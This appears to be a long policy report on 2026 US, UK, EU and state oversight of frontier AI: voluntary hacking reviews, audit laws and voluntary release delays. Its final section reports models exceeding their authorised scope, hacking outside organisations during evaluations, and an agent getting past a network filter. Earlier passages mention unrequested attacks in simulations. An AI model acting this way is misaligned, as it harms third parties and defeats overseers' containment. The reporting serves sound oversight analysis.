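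The 30 days therefore come before release to partners, and the public may have to wait much longer. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government's window could have opened on 8 March and would have closed on 7 April, when the Glasswing partners got the model. The public launch of Fable 5 came nine weeks after that. The order doesn't explain how the window works when a developer releases a model directly to the public.

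Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still comply with the order. The full thirty days contains 20 to 22 working days if there are no public holidays, which is about what the EU code suggests for most evaluations.

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This disclaimer covers only Section 3, so it doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

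The order also lets developers choose when to approach the government and doesn't require them to return with an updated version. This could be a serious gap, because a later checkpoint may be better at hacking than the first, as happened with Mythos Preview.

### How the window shrank

In early May the White House was considering a much broader review. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that one option was a formal government role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials preferred giving the government first access to new models but no power to block them. The signed order is closer to that idea, but the government gets access only if the developer agrees.

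On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on a planned voluntary framework, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day. He said he disliked some aspects of it and did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China, the Miami Herald reported. Twelve days later he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

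The shorter window fits Trump's concern about competition, but his remarks don't establish that he objected to the length of the review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the signed order "gets the balance right".

According to Amodei, US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day review could use up most of a company's lead. A 30-day review would reduce the delay but would be too short for some tests, such as the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, which took eight weeks. Hacking tests are usually quicker because testers can automate many of them, so the shorter window is less of a constraint on a review that covers only hacking.

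### What a hacking threshold leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a model mainly on biological data. The model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but it is poor at writing software and can't break into a practice network. It would fall below the NSA's threshold, so the developer could release it without any review under the order.

The gap is probably smaller for general-purpose models, because broad improvements often raise several abilities at once. Astra and Mythos 5, for example, were strong in both hacking and biology, so they might well have met the hacking threshold. The order doesn't limit the government's tests of a covered model to hacking, so agencies could also test its biology skills during the 30 days, though they don't have to.

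Separate agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, fill part of the gap. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the centre access to models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their agreements at the same time. The centre tests models for risks from biology and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

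Developers sign these agreements voluntarily, and Meta was not among the five companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered major new models before and after release, which goes further than the order. But those agreements did not require the government to tell the public about its tests. If the centre found that a model was dangerous in biology, the model would not become a covered frontier model or face a 30-day review as a result.

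The European and British arrangements cover more risks than the order, but none of the four schemes makes a developer wait for official approval before every release:

| Scheme | What the tests cover | When they take place | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | When the developer comes forward, with up to 30 days before partner release | None |
| CAISI agreements | Hacking, biology and chemical weapons | Before release, and also afterwards under the 2024 agreements | None |
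| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities and risk of misuse | When a developer gives it access | None |
| EU code and AI Act | At least four kinds of risk, including biology and loss of control | Before release and at later updates | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

A developer that sells its biology model in Europe might still have to assess the risk there, but only if the model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a specialised model might not qualify.

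A test of hacking ability can also miss dangerous behaviour, such as Astra's unrequested attacks in the UK institute's simulations. The NSA could correctly decide that a model is covered without knowing whether the model stays within its instructions.

### A framework the public can't read

The agencies completed the framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House still had not published it on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it, a week after OpenAI began to roll out Astra.

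Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results.

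The framework also reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a company can withdraw or add a filter to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. Testers can examine an open model without the developer's help once it is public, but by then attackers have it too. The exclusion matters little while open models are well behind the best closed ones at hacking, but it will matter much more if they catch up.

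On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration for a public framework. They wanted to know how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They suggested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. One of their concerns was that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

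Secrecy affects smaller developers most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have seen at least a draft, and they have the security staff and government contacts to arrange a review. A smaller company may not know whether its model is likely to be covered until it asks.

### Astra's review

The government was influencing releases before the framework existed. In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

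Astra then went through the new voluntary review. On 7 August, when OpenAI slowed work on the model, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In early September, Altman called the review a "productive process" in an interview with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

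It isn't clear when the agencies received Astra, what they found, or whether the NSA formally designated it as a covered frontier model. If they received it after OpenAI's announcement on 7 August, they had at most 27 days before the rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI was building new safeguards during the same weeks, so the review may not have delayed the launch. Altman's praise is weak evidence of the review's quality, because he was speaking to a cabinet minister whose department had recently taken a competitor's model off the market.

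The administration also influences who gets access to a model after the review. Under the order, companies and the government choose trusted partners together. In July, however, CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the lists of partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official responded that participation was voluntary and that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases".

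Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since approving a list of partners isn't the same as approving a release. But when a model goes only to partners, the two differ little in practice. Developers also have reasons to cooperate that the order doesn't mention. Campus Technology points to government contracts, research funding and export controls, and the Fable 5 suspension had already shown what export controls could do. A company may therefore treat a voluntary review as compulsory, even though the review lacks the published rules and right of appeal that normally come with a legal requirement.

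### American tests before British ones

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story, which Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* summarises. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before companies shared the models with partner countries. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

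The official said this was the government's policy for every new frontier model. The UK institute had tested Astra before its release, which fits the policy only if US agencies had tested it first or had allowed an exception.

Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, explaining that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports a second case within a month in which Anthropic declined to submit a model. Anthropic named no government body among the outside testers of Opus 5.5, released on 22 September.

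On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that US developers could again share models with the institute before release. Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately commented, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. It isn't clear whether the institute later received Mythos 5.1.

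The concern behind the request was reasonable. Every extra organisation with access to a powerful hacking model adds some risk of a leak, and a government may want to fix its own systems before other countries learn what the model can do. But those fixes could take far longer than testing the model. If the UK had to wait until American systems were secure, it might not get the model before the public did.

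National reviews delay a release longer when they happen one after another. Suppose a model is ready for testing on 1 October, the US review takes 30 days and the UK review takes 14. If both start at once, they finish by 31 October. If the UK has to wait for the US to finish, its review ends on 14 November. A developer that kept to its original date would have to release the model to partners before the British tests had begun.

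The more likely result is therefore worse testing. The UK institute already had little time for its recent tests, with only three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, and a developer is unlikely to add two weeks to its schedule for a voluntary test. The public would also learn less without the British tests, because the institute published its results for Mythos Preview and Astra, some of them less favourable than OpenAI's own, while the American cyber tests are classified.

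Waiting could help the second team if it received the first team's results and didn't have to repeat those tests. That would require the US to share classified findings quickly enough to be useful.

### A centre with $10 million a year

The US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

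The centre's annual budget is very small compared with what developers spend. Computing for just one part of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra cost an assumed $600,000 or so, which would be 6% of that budget, excluding pay for staff to interpret the results.

The NSA and other agencies also do some of the work under the order, so the centre's budget covers only part of US testing capacity. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the order provides no new money. The order also leaves the agencies' technical roles and resources unclear, including for the classified benchmark.

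Reviews also tend to arrive in groups. Between 1 and 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released five distinct models: Mythos 5.1 (with Fable 5.1), Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each had received a full 30-day review ending on its release date, the reviews would have overlapped and the government would have needed up to five teams at once. A single team reviewing one model at a time would have needed 150 days. Screening could reduce the number of reviews, since Sol and Luna were cheaper models and might have fallen below the threshold.

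OpenAI wants the centre to have more money. But the company argues that developers should decide when to release a model and that a lack of government staff should not delay them, according to an article reposted on longform.social. This is fair to developers, who have no control over government hiring. But if the release date is fixed and the centre is short of staff, it has to do fewer tests, which makes the review worse without causing any visible delay.

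The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who was new to the job, was pushed out in April after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, is now also the centre's acting director. Without a permanent director, the centre may find it harder to recruit specialists or resist political pressure.

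The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the centre developed with the NSA and CISA for cases where AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

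In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check for interference while the centre keeps its reports on models private.

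More staff wouldn't solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Such tests can miss a serious mistake along the way. A hacking benchmark that records only whether an attack succeeded would have the same weakness, but reading every step takes much more expert time.

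The administration is relying more on private auditors. In September, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord in which companies promised to work with external auditors and set up an independent committee. The companies planned to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and have the committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These auditors could take on some of the centre's work. But the companies would choose and pay them, and the administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor the accord.

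### Classified tests and independent assessors

There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. Attackers could use detailed offensive hacking tasks to evaluate and improve their own tools. Secret tasks are also less likely to end up in a model's training data, the problem OpenAI suspected with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

That is a better argument for hiding the tasks than for hiding the rules, such as who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can challenge the result. NIST already runs a programme that tests models on hidden data, which suggests that an agency can protect its questions and still explain its methods. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to defend, because a developer could try to make its model score just below it. Even a short notice that a model had completed the tests, with a list of the general abilities they covered, would be useful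 to customers.

The order also lets the NSA director designate models under a standard his own agency helped write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside experts to catch mistakes. If the benchmark were too easy, the government would review models that posed little danger. If it were too hard or tested the wrong skills, a dangerous model could escape review, and the public would have no way to find out.

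The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure facilities and experience in both AI and hacking, so they could work with classified tests. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The government would still make the final decision.

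The assessors would be less independent of the government. Under the proposal, they would be chosen by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and already has contracts with them. They might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was flawed. Reporting their findings to Congress as well, in classified form if necessary, would reduce this risk.

The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. Assessors who checked the benchmark once or twice a year wouldn't delay any particular model, but if they had to check every designation, they would use up part of the 30 days.

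It also calls for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. A hospital network or a small electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access. The argument for secrecy hardly applies to these criteria, because publishing them would reveal nothing about the tests.

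## State laws that place duties on the developer

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that, unlike the federal scheme, are compulsory and public. Most of the duties fall on the company that trains a model. A large developer must write one safety framework for all its frontier models and publish a shorter report on each model it releases. None of the laws lets a regulator stop a release because a model is dangerous. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of each large developer, so oversight will cover the company as well as single capabilities and whole models.

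### Which companies the laws cover

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and their definitions are almost identical.

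All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. That is ten times the European Union's threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model that just crossed the EU's threshold would fall far short of the states'. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

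The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions but sold very little would not count as large. It would have to publish basic facts about each new model, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but nothing about its safety tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, in New York, companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

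### Duties for the company and for each model

The table compares the duties of large developers as set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
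| For the company as a whole | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
| For each new or substantially modified model | Public report by the time of release, with a summary of the risk assessments | The same | The same, with the summary in machine-readable form |
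| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | State emergency management agency, Attorney General and independent auditor |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
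| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

None of the laws prescribes a particular test or a minimum testing period. The developer describes in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Automated AI research is not on this list, though OpenAI and Anthropic both track it.

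Under California law, releasing a model to selected partners generally counts as a deployment and requires a report, but giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to the Glasswing partners in April 2026 was therefore probably a deployment. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information, so the duty adds little work for developers that already publish one. Each developer decides in its framework which updates count as substantial modifications.

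The laws also make a large developer's own promises enforceable, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it breaks its framework. But the developer can loosen the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It also has an incentive to promise less initially, since a vague commitment is harder to break. Stelling and colleagues found companies' policies too vague before any of these laws took effect.

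### Why no state can block a release

New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the developer doesn't have to show that a model is safe. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

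The larger penalties are also small for the biggest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be 200 times as much. Penalties for several violations could add up to more, and a public finding that a company broke its own rules might harm it more than the penalty. Still, a developer determined to release a dangerous model could afford the penalty.

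### How California lost its audits and Illinois adopted them

SB 53 grew out of work that Newsom requested in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and others check their claims. Its proposals included protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluators.

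An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped the audits to address opposition and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is largely right, although developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

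Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind. New York has no audit requirement.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and public statements. The company must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on site. The auditor describes any material departures from the rules, recommends improvements and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The company publishes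 a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor does not have to test any models or decide whether the developer's thresholds are sensible. A developer could set a very high threshold for dangerous hacking ability, follow its framework exactly and pass the audit. The audit would be more useful for catching a developer whose staff ignored a good framework under pressure to release.

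A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who might be lenient in order to be hired again. The act does not define a financial interest, and it isn't clear whether a commercial partnership like Anthropic's with Accenture would disqualify an auditor.

### What a yearly audit can miss

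One audit can cover matters that affect many models, such as how staff draw out a model's full ability, who can delay a release and whether the safety team has enough people. Repeating this review for every model would be wasteful. An auditor may also find problems that can't be seen by examining one model alone. METR, for example, needed records covering several models to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

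Suppose a developer releases ten models in a year and the auditor examines the test records of three, chosen at random. If staff skipped a required test on one model, the auditor has a 30% chance of picking that model. If they skipped it on five, the chance of picking at least one of the five is 1 − (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8), or about 92%. The audit is therefore much more likely to detect repeated skipping than a single skipped test. The auditor could examine the records of all ten models, but that would take longer, and the act doesn't specify how many to examine.

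The audit could also come too late. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity between February and September 2026, so an auditor who visited each January would not have seen the change until January 2027. The problem with Claude Fable 5's filters emerged within three days of its release. An annual audit can establish whether a company is prepared for such events, but someone still has to test each model and watch for changes after release.

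### Recommendations for frontier AI auditing

To deal with this timing problem, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic, detailed reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover things that change quickly. Because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, the paper also recommends that auditors state the conditions under which it holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

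One proposal would have audits cover the whole company, including its security, how managers make safety decisions, and models used only by its own staff. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would verify the company's claims and also judge its practices against the law and the best practices in the industry. In Illinois, by contrast, the auditor mainly checks compliance.

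Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which are separate from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives auditors more access to private information and relies less on what the company says. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

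The paper also suggests limits on moving between jobs in industry and auditing, standard contracts that make it harder to seek out a lenient auditor, and other ways to pay for audits. A non-profit body would supervise the auditors, as a US board does for firms that audit public companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But its independence proposals would also constrain those organisations.

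### California's first year

Ten months after SB 53 took effect, the Carnegie Endowment published a study of how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so dangers that were once hypothetical had now been documented. The researchers see the law as a way to gather evidence, since regulating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting too long may leave people exposed.

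Singer and colleagues discuss decisions California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI, better information about serious incidents and a plan for AI systems that fully automate AI research. One contributor has since joined the state office that receives these incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

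The law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may contribute to the shortage of information. An event usually qualifies only if it causes death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Nobody was reported injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under SB 53. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so there is little official evidence of how well reporting works.

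### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block releases

Anthropic supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it argued that transparency was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law, written mainly for the US federal government, that would let the government block or deter deployment of any model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

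The proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU, but only if the company earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which state laws treat as small. Developers would have to address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also have to publish regular risk reports on the company as a whole, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of those reports and the underlying tests.

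Anthropic proposes combining company-level duties with government power over individual models. It also proposes safeguards against misuse of that power and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter approach. Anthropic thinks states should remain free to regulate frontier AI until Congress passes a law at least as strong as its proposal.

The proposal could also serve Anthropic's interests. The company is unwilling to promise a pause that its competitors might not match, and a law that applied to all its main American competitors would reduce that problem.

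### Cost, incumbents and regulatory discretion

The companies that have to pay for audits can probably afford them. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took roughly 28 person-weeks. If an Illinois audit took ten times as much work, at an assumed $10,000 per person-week, it would cost $2.8 million. That is 0.56% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, though the company's own staff would also spend time on it. The yearly audit isn't tied to a launch, so it needn't delay one. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger problem than the fee, especially if the same people also test models before release.

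Three sets of state rules also mean more legal work, though their common template reduces it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers can use the time before 2028 to work out how to combine their compliance programmes. Industry groups have still resisted such rules. Another California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis lists the Chamber of Progress among SB 53's opponents and reports that TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

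The rules could protect established companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams, published frameworks and relationships with evaluators, while a growing competitor would have to build these as it approached $500 million in revenue. Companies below the threshold avoid that burden, but a dangerous model from one of them would get less scrutiny. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. A threshold based on research spending as well as revenue would be better, because it would exempt most small companies but still cover one that could afford to train a leading model.

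Regulatory discretion is a harder problem. A government with the power to block models might use it for political reasons, or act on weak evidence because officials fear blame for a disaster. The June suspension of Fable 5 supports this worry, but the government relied on existing law, so refusing to create a new power wouldn't prevent a similar order. A law with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal could give developers more protection than they had in June.

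Limiting discretion too much is also a problem, because fixed definitions can become outdated. California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered and left a state department to recommend changes to the legislature each year, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025) explains. New York lets its new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Some flexibility over reporting rules seems reasonable, since a mistaken one gives a developer extra paperwork, which is less harmful than the months of sales it could lose if a regulator mistakenly blocked a model.

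## GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's delays and what held models back

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily held back several models and a training run. One model behaved badly in tests, others lacked good enough filters, and Anthropic postponed the training run as a precaution. OpenAI also proposed that all developers use perplexity, a general measure of a model's ability, to help decide when they must stop and meet a shared safety standard.

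### A release stopped by the model's behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. It shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September. It adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

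A model's authorised scope is the actions and systems that its user or developer has allowed. For example, an agent with permission to fix a bug in one program exceeds its scope if it gives itself access to another team's files to finish faster, even if the fix works.

OpenAI's decision was therefore about the model's propensity to overstep, which the capability ratings in its Preparedness Framework don't measure. This also made a partial release harder. OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra in September because it knew which hacking functions to restrict. But a model can overstep during almost any task that involves tools, so OpenAI had no single function to withhold from GPT-6.1 Astra. It could have released a version without tools, but this would have been much less useful as an agent.

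The delay came from a failed test, and OpenAI could end it only by changing the model or the controls around it. If it retrained the model, it would also need new tests, because the model might have learned to behave well only in situations that resembled the old tests. Unless OpenAI publishes the scores and a pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what would justify releasing it.

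### Tests that caused incidents

By then, several developers had found that their tests could do damage outside their own companies. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured cyber test, run by Irregular, let the model reach the internet. Google reported in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. According to KTVU, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

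In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government sites.

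These halts happened mainly because safeguards around the tests were missing. Testers in a cyber evaluation tell a model to attack something, often after removing its refusals, so the test environment must contain the model even if it is as capable as they fear. Staff could have found some of the faults without running a model, by checking whether the test environment could reach the internet.

But a faulty barrier explains only part of an incident, because the model also has to go through it. According to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic initially told Congress that misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals caused its incidents, and later walked this back. Repairing the network makes the next test less dangerous but doesn't change what the model will do if it finds another opening.

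Halting an evaluation also has a drawback. The developer must either delay the launch until it has the result or release the model knowing less about it than it otherwise would.

### Three separate delays at Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. This included three delays:

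| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of some new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were not good enough | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work continued |

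Some news reports merged the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to a model's public release and its use by employees. The passage it quotes from the essay describes those as separate decisions and gives no six-week limit for either. The six weeks apply to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

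The pretraining delay was a precaution. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The new model could not have failed a test, because Anthropic had not started training it.

Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work. It had already reassigned dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began assessing major changes to its training methods before adopting them, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor.

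A six-week delay in pretraining may not delay the finished model by six weeks. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research would continue, so Anthropic could use some of that time to prepare a more efficient training run. Anthropic could also extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic paused general releases because it found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, the models themselves may have behaved acceptably, and Anthropic could release them once the classifiers were ready. Anthropic still launched updates to its Mythos and Fable models during the pause, according to Scripps News.

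The internal delay had mixed causes. Anthropic limited the use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened its controls, and it isn't clear which took longer. If the tests finished first, missing safeguards caused the rest of the delay, and faster testing would not have shortened it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clearer example of a delay caused by testing. In February 2025, shortly before the planned launch, Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons, and he gave them time for more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. Amodei called the decision "painful" because of the competitive pressure.

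Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pretraining delay, because only the company knew the original date and decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already said in its stock market filing of 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month. Meanwhile, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

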